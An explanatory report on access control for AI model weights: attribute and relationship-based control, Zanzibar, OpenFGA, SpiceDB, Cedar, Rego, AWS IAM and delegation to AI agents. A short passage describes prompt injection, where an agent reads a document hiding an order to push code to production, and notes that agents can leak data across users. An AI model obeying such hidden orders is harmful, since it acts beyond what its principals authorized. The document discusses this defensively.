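If an engineer uploads a checkpoint without a label, the laboratory's rule denies access because there is no label to compare with anyone's clearance. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a project that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends denying access by default. A rule that let project members read everything except checkpoints labelled "critical" would give all of them access to the unlabelled one. The administrator can require a label on every upload, but an engineer in a hurry may pick whichever value causes the fewest complaints.

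Outdated values are harder to notice. Fetching every attribute over the network for every decision is slow, so systems often keep local copies. Hu and colleagues warn that a change to a person's permissions may not take effect until the next refresh. If the decision point refreshed its copy of the project register every hour, Maya could have time to complete the 27-minute download of the flagship after the lead had removed her from the register.

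The acceptable delay depends on the setting. Hu and colleagues give the example of a ship with a poor connection, which might store its crew's attributes for an entire voyage because the crew hardly changes. A laboratory whose staff change projects every few weeks has less reason to rely on old attributes. It could fetch fresh values whenever a person requests a restricted checkpoint and use stored ones when training jobs restart automatically. A crashed run could then load its last checkpoint even if the project register failed at night.

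### Copies and fine-tuned checkpoints

S3 stores a file's tags separately from its contents. When S3 automatically replicates a bucket to another location, it copies the tags too if it has permission to read them, according to AWS's *Object Tagging*. A copy on a researcher's disk, however, has no tag. The laboratory could write the label into the checkpoint file itself, but someone with a copy could remove it.

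When Jonas fine-tunes the restricted flagship, his program reads its weights, adjusts them and saves the result as a new file. S3 doesn't record that the file came from the flagship, so the new checkpoint has only the tags that Jonas or his program supplies. It may deserve the same label or a higher one, because it contains most of what the original learned and may also be more useful to a thief. The same applies to a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

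The laboratory can require a label on the new file, but it cannot require the right one unless it knows which checkpoint the file was derived from. The training program could look up the labels of all the checkpoints it loads and give its output the highest label among them, but researchers who can run their own code could bypass that program. A stronger solution is for the system itself to propagate labels, without letting owners waive them.

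Hu and colleagues raise a related risk for organizations that share data. If one organization refuses someone access to a file, that person should not be able to get it from another organization that holds the same file. If the flagship were sent to an outside evaluator, both organizations would hold it and would have to agree on what "restricted" means.

### Nationality and export law

Export law can make a person's nationality relevant to whether they may read a checkpoint. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review quotes the US rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the flagship checkpoint were controlled, letting a French researcher open it in California could require a license, even though the file never left the United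 States.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, briefly put model weights on the list of controlled items, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and announced its withdrawal that May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The new restrictions cover chips, chip production and remote access to computing power, so weights no longer have their own entry on the list.

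The government can still impose a requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which Lawfare says takes effect at once, without the usual public consultation. On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not verify in real time the attribute that determined access, each user's nationality.

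The department later relaxed the restriction. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says developers who host their models in the United States are in a "regulatory gray zone". The Harvard essay suggests letting a foreign customer query a model is probably not a release of technology, but it makes an exception for employees who use the weights directly. The legal risk is therefore clearer for a laboratory's researchers than for its customers.

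The law firm behind Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says developers and their customers need to consider internal controls on users' nationality. Hu and colleagues list nationality and "US Person status" as possible attributes. A single nationality field would be a poor basis for a decision, since people can have two citizenships, and permanent residency matters too. The laboratory could instead add this condition to its rule:

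controlled(c) = no or authorized(p, c) = yes

The legal team would set both values. The condition has no effect unless a checkpoint is controlled, and the storage system never needs anyone's passport details. If a letter like Anthropic's arrived, nobody could read the checkpoint until the lawyers had reviewed the staff, but reviewing 60 people might not take long. Some information would still leak. Hu and colleagues warn that patterns of approval and refusal can reveal people's attributes, and if only one project member cannot open a checkpoint, the others may guess why.

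### Fewer roles, harder audits

OWASP advises developers to base access control on attributes and relationships rather than roles in most applications. It argues that roles are poorly suited to decisions that concern individual files or depend on several conditions at once, and that testing and auditing become harder as the number of roles grows. RAND's *Access Controls*, a page in its guide to AI security, repeats this advice but adds "where appropriate".

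The qualification is sensible because OWASP's advice is for software applications, including ones that serve many separate customers, and a laboratory with 60 employees doesn't have all the same problems. NCC Group expects most attribute-based systems to keep some roles, and the example laboratory could keep them for its infrastructure engineers and release approvers.

Hu and colleagues are less optimistic than OWASP about audits, because an attribute rule does not name the people it lets in. To find out who can read the flagship, a company may have to simulate a request from every known user, which takes considerable effort in a large organization with many sources of attributes. The example laboratory would need only 60 simulated requests per checkpoint, plus some for its programs and AI agents. Researchers have built tools for this kind of query, and *ABAC Lab* (Bui, Mauvais and colleagues,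 2025) describes one.

The resulting list is correct only for the attribute values at that moment. It omits a project lead who could add himself to Project 7 tomorrow and the engineer who could relabel the checkpoint, so an auditor also needs to know who can edit the register, the clearances, the tags and the rules. The laboratory could run the simulation every night and have someone check any new names on the list.

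### The cost of switching to attributes

A laboratory with years of individual permissions and roles can use policy mining to derive its rules automatically instead of writing them from scratch. An algorithm takes the existing permissions, or a log of past decisions, along with the attributes of people and files, and searches for a small set of rules that gives the same results. Researchers test these algorithms by generating permissions from a known policy, giving the algorithm only those permissions and the attributes, and comparing its rules with the originals.

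Rules can be far more compact than permissions. In the largest dataset of Bui and colleagues, based on a company's document-processing service, 25 rules grant 32,961 permissions to 500 users. Few real datasets are public, because companies do not want to reveal who can access what. Bui and colleagues took the rules from a real case but generated the users and documents with a program, and they left out conditions on time, which Maya's six weeks depend on.

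Real permissions may not follow any rule. Bui and colleagues excluded a set of Amazon access records partly because some users with identical attributes had different access. Suppose Maya and a colleague have the same clearance and project, but only the colleague can read an old checkpoint because she once asked the engineer who saved it. A rule based on those attributes would have to give access to both or neither. Hu and colleagues write that such cases arise because data owners often decide by unwritten criteria, such as whether they know the person. Someone then has to find out whether the old permission had a good reason or was a mistake, because the algorithm can't determine this.

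Writing the rules from an existing policy document is also error-prone. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied the five policies in ABAC Lab. They turned sentences such as "only X may do Y" into strict prohibitions and checked them against everything the full policy allowed. Of 23 prohibitions that one of the researchers wrote, 16 blocked at least one legitimate request. Three language models did about as badly, with 63 of 109 prohibitions faulty. Unchecked, the four sets of prohibitions would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access the policies granted.

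The main cause was that a sentence in one part of a policy often did not account for permissions in another. In 97% of the conflicts, a different rule granted the access. The laboratory might write "only members of Project 7 may read the flagship" and accidentally lock out the infrastructure engineers who repair its storage. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that an exhaustive check removed the problem in these policies, but the check needs a reliable statement of what the policy should allow, and permissions that have accumulated by accident do not provide one.

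Hu and colleagues caution that the cost of attribute-based control may exceed its benefits in the long term, and that some people will lose access they need during the transition. They recommend starting with resources that are already well defined and documented. For the example laboratory, these would be the flagship and perhaps a few other restricted checkpoints. Before enforcing the new rule, the laboratory could compare the rule's decisions with the existing permissions for a few weeks and ask the researchers about every difference.

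## Google's Zanzibar and permissions that follow a project

The attribute rule treats Project 7 as a fact about Maya. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) instead follows stored links, here from Maya to the project and from the project to the checkpoint.

### From friends of friends to patient records

Relationship-based access control comes from social networks, where people may share a photo album with friends of friends. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, credited Gates with the name and proposed using the method outside social networks. A role describes one person, such as a doctor, while a relation connects two people, such as a doctor and a particular patient. A policy can combine roles only with "and", "or" and "not", but it can also chain relations, as in a friend of a friend.

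Fong points out that such chains delegate trust. If Maya shares an album with friends of friends, her friends decide who else can see it. The laboratory likewise has to trust whoever adds members to Project 7.

In *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS*, Rizvi, Fong and colleagues (2015) added relationship checks to a medical records system that clinics in many countries use. Its roles could give doctors access to patient records, but could not restrict a record to the patient's own doctor. The extended system checks roles first, then relationships, and allows a request only if both checks pass.

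The change made access checks loop endlessly. Each check had to look up the patient's relatives, but they are part of the medical record, so the lookup triggered another check. Rizvi and colleagues solved this by giving the checking code a separate way to read the data without an access check. A laboratory that uses its project register for both planning and permissions may need a similar bypass, and would have to protect it well.

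### How Zanzibar stores and checks permissions

Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that stores permissions and answers access requests for Google Drive, Photos, YouTube, Calendar and many other services. Each stored link is a relation tuple:

object#relation@user

The last part can be one person or a set of people. For example, project:7#member means all members of Project 7. Zanzibar identifies people by number, but names are easier to read here. The laboratory might have these tuples:

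| Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| project:7#member@maya | Maya is a member of Project 7 |
| checkpoint:flagship#reader@project:7#member | Members of Project 7 can read the flagship |
| checkpoint:pruned#reader@project:7#member | They can also read "pruned", a colleague's smaller version |
| checkpoint:edited#owner@maya | Maya owns "edited", a modified flagship that she saved |
| team:pretraining#member@maya | Maya is on the pretraining team |
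| group:launch#member@team:pretraining#member | Everyone on that team is in the launch group |
| checkpoint:flagship#reader@group:launch#member | The launch group can read the flagship |

People forget tuples like the last two. An engineer put the whole pretraining team in the launch group so they could see the schedule, and months later someone else let the group read the flagship model.

An administrator can write rules that derive one relation from another, so tuples do not have to spell out every permission. A rule might make every owner of a checkpoint a reader too. Another kind follows a link to a second object, for instance to give a document the same readers as its folder. Rules can also combine sets of people by union, intersection or exclusion.

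Leaving such rules aside, Pang and colleagues define a check of whether user U has a relation to an object as follows:

CHECK(U, object#relation) is true if there is a tuple object#relation@U, or a tuple object#relation@U′ where U′ is a set of people and CHECK(U, U′) is true

The definition refers to itself, so a check is a search through a graph. When Maya asks to read the flagship, Zanzibar proceeds roughly like this:

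1. It looks for a tuple that names Maya herself as a reader of the flagship and finds none.
2. It finds two sets of people among the readers, the members of Project 7 and the launch group.
3. It searches both at the same time. The first tuple in the table shows that Maya is in Project 7, so Zanzibar allows the request and cancels the rest of the search.

The search can stop at the first path that grants access, so a record of Maya's approved requests would not show that she has a second path to the flagship.

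### What Maya keeps when she leaves

After six weeks, the project lead deletes the tuple project:7#member@maya. Assume the rule that owners can read their checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Before | After | Remaining path |
|---|---|---|---|
| pruned | Can read | Cannot read | None |
| flagship | Can read | Can read | Pretraining team, then launch group |
| edited | Can read | Can read | She owns it |

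The deletion worked, but Maya can still read the most valuable file, as she could before she joined the project. To end her access, an administrator would have to delete the launch group's permission, or remove either her or her whole team from the group.

Even then she would keep "edited". The laboratory can fix this with a tuple that records the flagship as the parent of "edited", and a rule for modified checkpoints:

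reader(c) = (direct readers of c ∪ owners of c) ∩ readers of c's parent

Maya then loses access to "edited" as soon as she can no longer read the flagship. The same rule works for a modified version of a modified version. Original checkpoints need a separate rule, because this one would lock everyone out of a checkpoint that has no parent. The parent-based rule also solves part of the problem that sensitivity labels did not carry over to fine-tuned checkpoints automatically, but only if the training program reliably records the parent.

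An administrator can look for forgotten paths with Zanzibar's Expand function, which returns the people and groups behind a permission as a tree. The Read function is less suitable because it returns only stored tuples and does not apply the rules. An auditor who used it to list the readers of "edited" would not find Maya.

### The "new enemy" problem

Google keeps copies of Zanzibar's data around the world, and a change takes time to reach them all. Suppose a simpler system had the same delay and its copies could receive changes in any order:

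- **14:00:00:** The project lead removes Maya from Project 7.
- **14:00:05:** Jonas adds a new checkpoint, which the project's members can read.
- **14:00:06:** Maya requests it. The nearest copy of the data already includes the new checkpoint, but not her removal.

The system would let her read a file that did not exist while she was a member. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar avoids it by storing permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives each change a timestamp consistent with the order of events. Each check uses a snapshot containing every change up to one moment and none after it. A snapshot from 13:59:58 contains neither her removal nor the new checkpoint, so nobody can read the checkpoint yet. A snapshot from 14:00:05 contains both, and no snapshot contains the checkpoint without the removal.

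Timestamps alone are not enough if Jonas puts new contents in an existing file. Suppose his training run keeps overwriting a checkpoint called "latest", which Project 7 can already read. At 14:00:05 the run changes the weights but not the permissions. If Zanzibar then checked Maya's access against the snapshot from 13:59:58, it would find her in the project and allow her to read the new weights.

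Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens called zookies. Before saving the new weights, the storage service confirms with Zanzibar that Jonas may write to the file. Zanzibar checks this against its latest data and returns a token that encodes a timestamp later than Maya's removal. The service saves the token with the weights. When Maya requests the file, the service sends the token to Zanzibar, which must check her access against a snapshot at least that recent. The snapshot includes her removal, so she cannot read the file.

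The token protects only content saved after the removal. The flagship may not have changed for months, and its token would be equally old. If Maya requested it a second after her removal, Zanzibar could still use permission data from just before the removal and allow the request. The laboratory could prevent this by sending the token from the removal with later checks. A download already under way would still continue unless the storage service checked her permission again before sending each part of the file.

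### Scale and speed in 2019

By 2019, Zanzibar stored more than 2 trillion tuples, close to 100 terabytes, with full copies in over 30 locations. It ran on more than 10,000 servers and handled over 10 million requests per second. In a sample week in December 2018, access checks peaked at about 4.2 million per second, while permission changes peaked at 25,000 per second.

Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar answered 95% of requests in less than 10 milliseconds over three years of use. In a seven-day sample of checks that did not need very recent data, the median response time peaked at about 3 milliseconds and the 95th percentile at 11. The slowest one in a thousand took 93 milliseconds or more. Checks that need data from the last ten seconds are slower because they often require a round trip to servers in another region, but they made up only about 1% of all checks.

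Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, with less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. A request counted as successful if Zanzibar answered within 5 seconds, or within 15 if it needed recent data. Zanzibar usually answered well within these limits. A long outage would have been a serious problem because a service that gets no answer has to refuse access.

A 60-person laboratory needs far less capacity than Zanzibar provides. Zanzibar divides its data into more than 1,500 namespaces, each with its own object types and rules. The median namespace holds about 15,000 tuples, and the laboratory might need even fewer. Writing the rules could be harder than handling the volume of data, since the median configuration file is nearly 500 lines long.

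### OpenFGA and SpiceDB

Zanzibar is internal to Google, but the paper inspired two open-source systems that a laboratory could run itself. Developers at the identity company Okta and its subsidiary Auth0 created one of these, OpenFGA. They released it in June 2022 and later donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many widely used infrastructure projects. The foundation promoted it to "incubating", the middle of its three maturity levels, in October 2025. CNCF (2025) counted 37 companies that publicly acknowledged using it in production. One of them, Read AI, stores more than 5 billion tuples and gets 99% of its answers within 20 milliseconds, according to OpenFGA.

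The company AuthZed develops SpiceDB and sells a hosted version. According to an AuthZed case study, OpenAI uses the commercial service to control who sees which company documents in ChatGPT. When a business connects Google Drive, for instance, its employees should get answers based only on documents they are allowed to open. The system has processed more than 37 billion customer documents, but the case study doesn't mention model weights.

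The two systems handle the "new enemy" problem differently. SpiceDB has an equivalent of zookies called ZedTokens, but applications have to store them and send them back. By default, SpiceDB answers checks from whatever data is fastest to reach, and AuthZed's *Consistency* warns that relying on this setting alone leaves a window in which the problem can occur. An application can also request completely current data, but this makes checks considerably slower.

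OpenFGA has no such tokens, though its developers are considering them. It reads current data for every check unless an administrator turns on caching, the temporary storage of earlier answers. Applications can still ask for current data when caching is on, and OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, updated in September 2026, recommends doing this for documents that changed recently. The page's sample code mistakenly does the opposite, so an engineer who copied it would read current data for old documents but could get outdated answers for recently changed ones.

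Both projects are still active. In April, AuthZed (2026) announced SpiceDB 1.52.0, which also fixed a security flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46668* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, earlier versions could wrongly reuse a cached result when a condition contained nested lists. The institute rated the severity as low.

### Relationships and short projects

Somebody has to update the record when access should change, whether permissions depend on relationships, roles or attributes. *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (Nassar Kyriakidou, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that roles and attributes are too static for networks whose users and devices keep changing, and that relationships can adapt in real time. The paper's own prototype partly weakens this contrast, because its policies give a relation to "users with attribute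 A" from a given organization. A researcher who leaves a university also loses access only after the university revokes the credential.

Relationships make the update smaller. A new project with five members and three checkpoints needs eight tuples if everyone has the same rights, while the narrow-role design needed up to 12 new roles per project. Adding a sixth member takes one more tuple, which covers all three checkpoints. When the project ends, an administrator can delete the three tuples that link it to the checkpoints. Members then lose their access through the project, even if the register still lists every member.

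If nobody deletes those tuples, the project's members keep their access. The laboratory's projects are so short that its graph could soon contain more finished projects than active ones. A forgotten project is also a risk because its lead may still be able to add people to it.

Nested groups can spread access much further than the person who links them expects. Suppose someone added the 15-person pretraining team to the launch group with a tuple that looked harmless because the group could only read a schedule. After someone let the group read the flagship, all 15 could read it, as could anyone who joined the team later. Neither engineer necessarily made a mistake given what they knew. Before accepting a tuple that links two groups, the laboratory could have a program list everyone who would gain access to weights.

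Zanzibar has no publicly documented way to make access expire, according to *The Evolution of Expiration* (Zelinskie, 2025). SpiceDB, a later system, first handled expiry through conditions on tuples, but the application had to supply the current time with each request, and expired tuples stayed in the database (AuthZed, *Writing Relationships that Expire*). Since version 1.40, released in early 2025, a tuple can have its own expiry time, after which SpiceDB ignores it and eventually deletes it.

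OpenFGA uses a condition on the tuple:

current_time < grant_time + grant_duration

If Maya's membership were set to last six weeks, it would expire without anyone having to remember it. The laboratory could also put an end date on the tuple that links Project 7 to the flagship, which would cover every member at once. But an expiry date affects only the path it belongs to, so Maya could still read the flagship through the launch group.

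### AI agents that act for a person

If Maya asks an AI agent to analyse the flagship, the agent needs permission too. Using her password would give it all her permissions, and the logs would not distinguish its actions from hers. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead adds agents to an OpenFGA graph as a separate type of principal. A person can delegate a task to an agent, which can delegate parts of it to other agents. Each delegation is a tuple that may have a condition, such as an expiry time.

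An agent can read a file only if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who can read the file, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the file, such as a project or department. If Maya delegates to an agent for one hour and starts a session in Project 7, the agent can read "pruned". Once the lead removes Maya from the project, the agent can no longer read that file, even if the hour has not ended. It can still read the flagship if the session's scope covers it, because Maya keeps her access to the flagship through the launch group.

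The design also limits the effects of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI in a document. Ibrahim and Li give the example of an agent that reads a design document containing an order to push a company's code to production. The agent may try to follow the order, but the system refuses the action unless someone has separately delegated it. This works only if every action passes through the access check.

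Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their rules let an agent do something, the agent's delegation chain starts with a person who has the same permission. The proof doesn't require that person to be the one currently instructing the agent. Suppose Maya and Jonas both delegate to one shared agent. Maya then loses access to the flagship, while Jonas keeps his only through his membership in Project 7. The agent can still read the flagship because of Jonas, so Maya might ask it what she wants to know. Giving each person a separate agent account would prevent this.

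A second weakness is that the core rules use the same delegation tuple for every permission. If Maya can read and write a checkpoint but wants an agent only to read it, the agent could also write to it unless a condition on the tuple prevents this.

The additional tuples slow the system down somewhat. Ibrahim and Li tested their rules on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 767,000 tuples before they added agents, the median check time rose from 5.3 milliseconds to about 6.8. The average more than doubled, so some checks became much slower. Part of the increase may come from frequent changes to the graph, which were included only in the test with agents.

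Proposals differ on whether delegations belong in the graph. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) considers Zanzibar's model well suited to stable structures such as group memberships, but not to chains that agents build while they work. It proposes using a Zanzibar-like system for the basic permissions of each person and agent, and a separate component to decide what a chain of them may do together. Ibrahim and Li's approach allows one search to cover both basic permissions and delegations, but it requires new tuples whenever an agent starts a session or passes on a task, and somebody has to remove those tuples or give them an expiry time.

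Revocation is difficult with either approach when several paths grant access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that removes single links from a delegation graph but, by design, preserves access to a shared agent while at least one independent path remains valid. One person's departure therefore doesn't interrupt everyone else's work, but an administrator who wants to cut off an agent completely has to find every path to it.

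*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes two further problems that Zanzibar and its descendants do not handle on their own. An agent may combine information from several files it is allowed to read into a report that its reader should not see. Permissions can also change during a long task. If Maya's agent starts work on the flagship and she loses all access an hour later, a system that checks every action will refuse the agent's next request for the file, but the weights the agent has already loaded will still be in its memory.

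## Policy languages from Amazon and the Open Policy Agent project

The laboratory could write its access rules directly into the programs that need them. Its download tool would look up Maya's projects and the checkpoint's owner, and refuse her if neither gave her access. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems with this approach. Programmers easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and such mistakes account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor has to read the code to find out who has access. Changing the rules also means changing the program, sometimes in several places.

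With policy-as-code, the laboratory writes the rules in a formal language and keeps them under version control. A separate engine, the policy decision point, evaluates them. The choice of language affects which mistakes are easy to make and which a tool can find.

### Three Cedar policies for the laboratory

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon. It represents people, actions and resources as entities, each with a type and a name, such as User::"maya". An entity can have attributes and belong to other entities, as Maya belongs to Project 7. A request names a principal, an action and a resource, and can include a context, such as the time or the network address.

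A schema lists the types of entities and the actions that apply to them. The laboratory's could look like this:

```
entity Project, Team;
entity User in [Project, Team];
entity Checkpoint {
  project: Project, owner: User, exportApproved?: Bool
};
action read, write, delete, export
  appliesTo { principal: [User], resource: [Checkpoint] };
```

Three policies use this vocabulary:

```
// Member policy: project members may read.
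permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal in resource.project };

// Owner policy: owners may manage their checkpoints.
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { principal == resource.owner };

// Export policy: nobody may export without recorded approval.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
unless { resource has exportApproved && resource.exportApproved };
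```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, regardless of the order of the policies. The member policy follows a relation, and the owner policy compares an attribute. The laboratory could add a role-based rule that tests whether someone is in the infrastructure team, and it could also represent sensitivity labels as attributes.

Suppose Project 7 uses both the flagship, which an infrastructure engineer owns, and "edited", the modified version that Maya owns. Nobody has approved exporting either.

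| Maya's request | Member policy | Owner policy | Export policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the flagship | Permits | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allow |
| Export "edited" | Does not apply | Permits | Forbids | Deny |
| Delete the flagship | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deny |

When Maya asks to read the flagship, the member policy permits it because she belongs to the project recorded on that checkpoint. No forbid applies, so Cedar allows the request. When she tries to export "edited", the owner policy permits it, but the checkpoint has no recorded approval, so the forbid applies and Cedar refuses, because a forbid overrides a permit. Cedar also refuses her request to delete the flagship because no policy permits it.

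Since a forbid always overrides a permit, the laboratory can add permits later without weakening the export policy. The approval needs separate protection because the owner policy covers every action. If an engineer added an action for editing the exportApproved field, Maya could approve her own export. The laboratory would have to exclude that action from the owner policy and decide who may record an approval.

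### Checking policies against the schema

The export policy checks that the exportApproved field exists before reading its value. An engineer might omit this check to simplify the policy. The policy would then cause an error if nobody had recorded a decision on "edited", because the field would be missing. A policy that causes an error has no effect on the authorization decision, according to *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*. Ignoring a faulty forbid can therefore increase access, whereas ignoring a faulty permit only reduces it. In this case, Maya could export "edited" because the owner policy would still apply.

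Cedar's validator can catch the mistake before anyone uses the policy. The question mark in the schema marks exportApproved as optional, so the validator rejects any policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. It also catches misspelled attribute names and warns about policies that can never apply. Cutler and colleagues proved that a policy that passes validation cannot fail because of a missing attribute or a value of the wrong type, provided that the data match the schema and contain the entities involved. Validation is optional, so the laboratory should require it for every change.

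### Does an edit let anyone new read a checkpoint?

Suppose the post-training team needs the flagship, and an engineer changes the condition in the member policy to:

```
principal in resource.project || principal in Team::"post-training"
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". The engineer could test the new policy on a few requests, such as one from Jonas for the flagship, and every test might give the expected answer. Cedar's symbolic compiler instead translates the old and new policies into logical formulas. A program called an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can make a formula true, then looks for a request q and a set of entity data D such that:

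allowed_new(q, D) and not allowed_old(q, D) and action(q) = read

If the solver finds a solution, the engineer gets a concrete example. If it proves that there is none, the edit cannot give anyone new read access, whatever the project register contains. Here, it might return a request from Jonas to read a checkpoint in Project 9, which he has never worked on. The engineer meant to give the team only the flagship but forgot to restrict the new condition to it:

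```
principal in resource.project ||
(resource == Checkpoint::"flagship" && principal in Team::"post-training")
```

The solver would still return an example for the same question, because the team can now read the flagship. The engineer should therefore ask whether the edit allows any new reads of *other* checkpoints, and the solver can prove that it doesn't.

The translation must exclude group structures that Cedar's data model forbids. Otherwise, the solver could consider two teams that each belong to the other and report a false alarm. Constraining every possible team would prevent this, but the solver might then never reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy refers to only a finite number of entities, so constraining those is enough. The solver can therefore, in principle, always decide whether two policies are equivalent. They described this as the first such result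 for a non-trivial policy language.

Amazon published the compiler and a command-line tool in June 2025. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three shorter ones. The first lets owners see their photos, the second lets anyone see image files, and the third, a forbid, blocks private files. The tool classifies the three as "less permissive" than the original, although they look equivalent, because the forbid also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. The tool can also find permits that have no effect and policies that deny everything. The tool is meant as a starting point, so the laboratory would have to write its own program for a question as specific as the one about the flagship.

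### What a proof leaves open

The proof about the edit covers every possible state of the project register, including ones with serious mistakes. If the register still lists Maya after her six weeks, or an engineer records the wrong project on a checkpoint, the member policy gives people access they should not have. Adding someone to a group changes the data but not the policies, so comparing the old and new policies would not reveal it. This is the most important limitation for the laboratory, where group membership changes every few weeks but the policies might stay the same for months. The laboratory would still need the nightly list of who can currently read each checkpoint, which depends on the actual data.

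The proof also assumes that every program queries the engine before releasing weights, and that the engine works as specified. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved, for example, that a forbid always overrides a permit. These proofs do not directly cover the engine that companies use, which is written separately in Rust, so the developers run both versions on many random inputs and compare the results. These tests had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

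### Rego and Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is an older open-source engine with its own language, Rego. A rule that lets project members read checkpoints could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "read"
    input.checkpoint.project in input.user.projects
}
```

Rego has no built-in concept of permission. "Allow" is a name the author chose, and the first line makes refusal the default. Without that line, a request that matches no rule has no defined result, and the calling program has to treat that as a refusal. A rule called "deny" has no effect until another rule or the calling program uses its result. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tests language models on writing Rego, and even its simplest prompt has to specify denial by default.

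This freedom makes Rego useful for more than access requests. Companies use it with the cluster software Kubernetes, for tasks such as checking a job's settings before it starts, and with Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure. Rego can search through complex data in ways that Cedar can't. But this makes evaluation times harder to predict, and no method can decide in general whether two programs in a language of this kind are equivalent. The laboratory could test an edit to a Rego policy on thousands of requests, but it couldn't expect an answer as complete as the one Cedar's analysis gives.

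Open Policy Agent is the more established project. In 2021 it reached "graduated" status, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's highest maturity level. In August 2025 its creators moved to Apple, which uses the engine for its own cloud services. Apple did not buy their company, Styra, according to Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open*. Heise's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent* reports that the project remains open source under the foundation, with the same maintainers.

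Cedar has since joined the same foundation at its entry level, "sandbox", as InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) reports. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for AI agents. Its rules can refer to an agent's past actions, so the laboratory might use it to stop an agent from opening outside connections after it has read the flagship. Cedar could do this only if another program kept the history and supplied it with each request.

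### Speed tests from 2024

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with OpenFGA and Rego on three example applications. They generated random users, groups and files, and sent 100,000 requests for each dataset size. The table shows how many times faster Cedar was, based on median times averaged over all sizes.

| Example application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Document sharing, modelled on Google Drive | 28.7 | 60.4 |
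| Code repositories, modelled on GitHub | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| To-do lists | 35.2 | 42.8 |

In the document example, with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar, 219 in OpenFGA and 676 in Rego. The example laboratory is roughly this size, and even Rego's 0.7 milliseconds would make no difference to a 27-minute download there. Speed matters more for a service that checks millions of requests.

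The comparison favoured Cedar in some respects. All three applications have nested groups, which Cedar and OpenFGA handle directly but Rego has to search through in each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego would scale much better if the application worked out all the memberships in advance. They also ran OpenFGA with an in-memory store that its developers intended mainly for debugging and had not optimized. The times exclude fetching data from a database, which could take far longer than the decision.

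For the analysis, they rewrote each application's policies and used the solver to check whether the permissions had stayed the same. Translating and solving each check took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The laboratory could therefore run an analysis after every edit, though the example applications had fairly few policies.

Ten of the 15 authors worked at Amazon, and the other five did their part of the work there. The tests used Cedar 3.0.1. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) used version 4.13.0 in October 2026, so the exact ratios may no longer hold. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts Amherst have since tested Cedar independently, but they measured whether policies were correct, not how fast the engine ran.

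### How AWS combines several policies

A laboratory that keeps its checkpoints in Amazon S3 also depends on Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that decides requests to AWS services. Several kinds of IAM policy can apply to one request. An identity policy belongs to a person or role, and a bucket policy belongs to a bucket. A company can also set organization-wide limits for all its accounts. For a person and a bucket in the same account, the rules in AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* amount roughly to this:

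access = (identity policies ∪ bucket policy) ∩ organization limits − explicit denials

Either an identity policy or the bucket policy can grant access without the other. The organization limits don't grant access, but they must also allow the action. An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides everything else.

Two sensible policies can therefore open a bucket by mistake. Suppose one engineer gives all 60 employees an identity policy that lets them read the laboratory's shared documents. The policy leaves out the bucket that holds the flagship's weights. Another engineer wants to keep outsiders away from that bucket and attaches a bucket policy that lets anyone in the laboratory's account read it, assuming that readers will also need permission from their identity policy. AWS requires only one of the two, so every employee, program and AI agent with an identity in the account can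 now read the weights. The organization limits don't help because employees need to read other buckets.

The second engineer should have written a denial for everyone outside the account, which would have kept outsiders away without granting anything to employees. Encrypting the checkpoint with a separate key would also have helped, because AWS makes an exception for encryption keys, whose policies must explicitly allow access. The same mistake is possible in Cedar, where a single permit is enough unless a forbid applies. An analysis tool could find the mistake by checking whether anyone outside a short list can read the bucket, but only if it examined both policies together. Amazon had such a tool for IAM, called Zelkova, by 2018.

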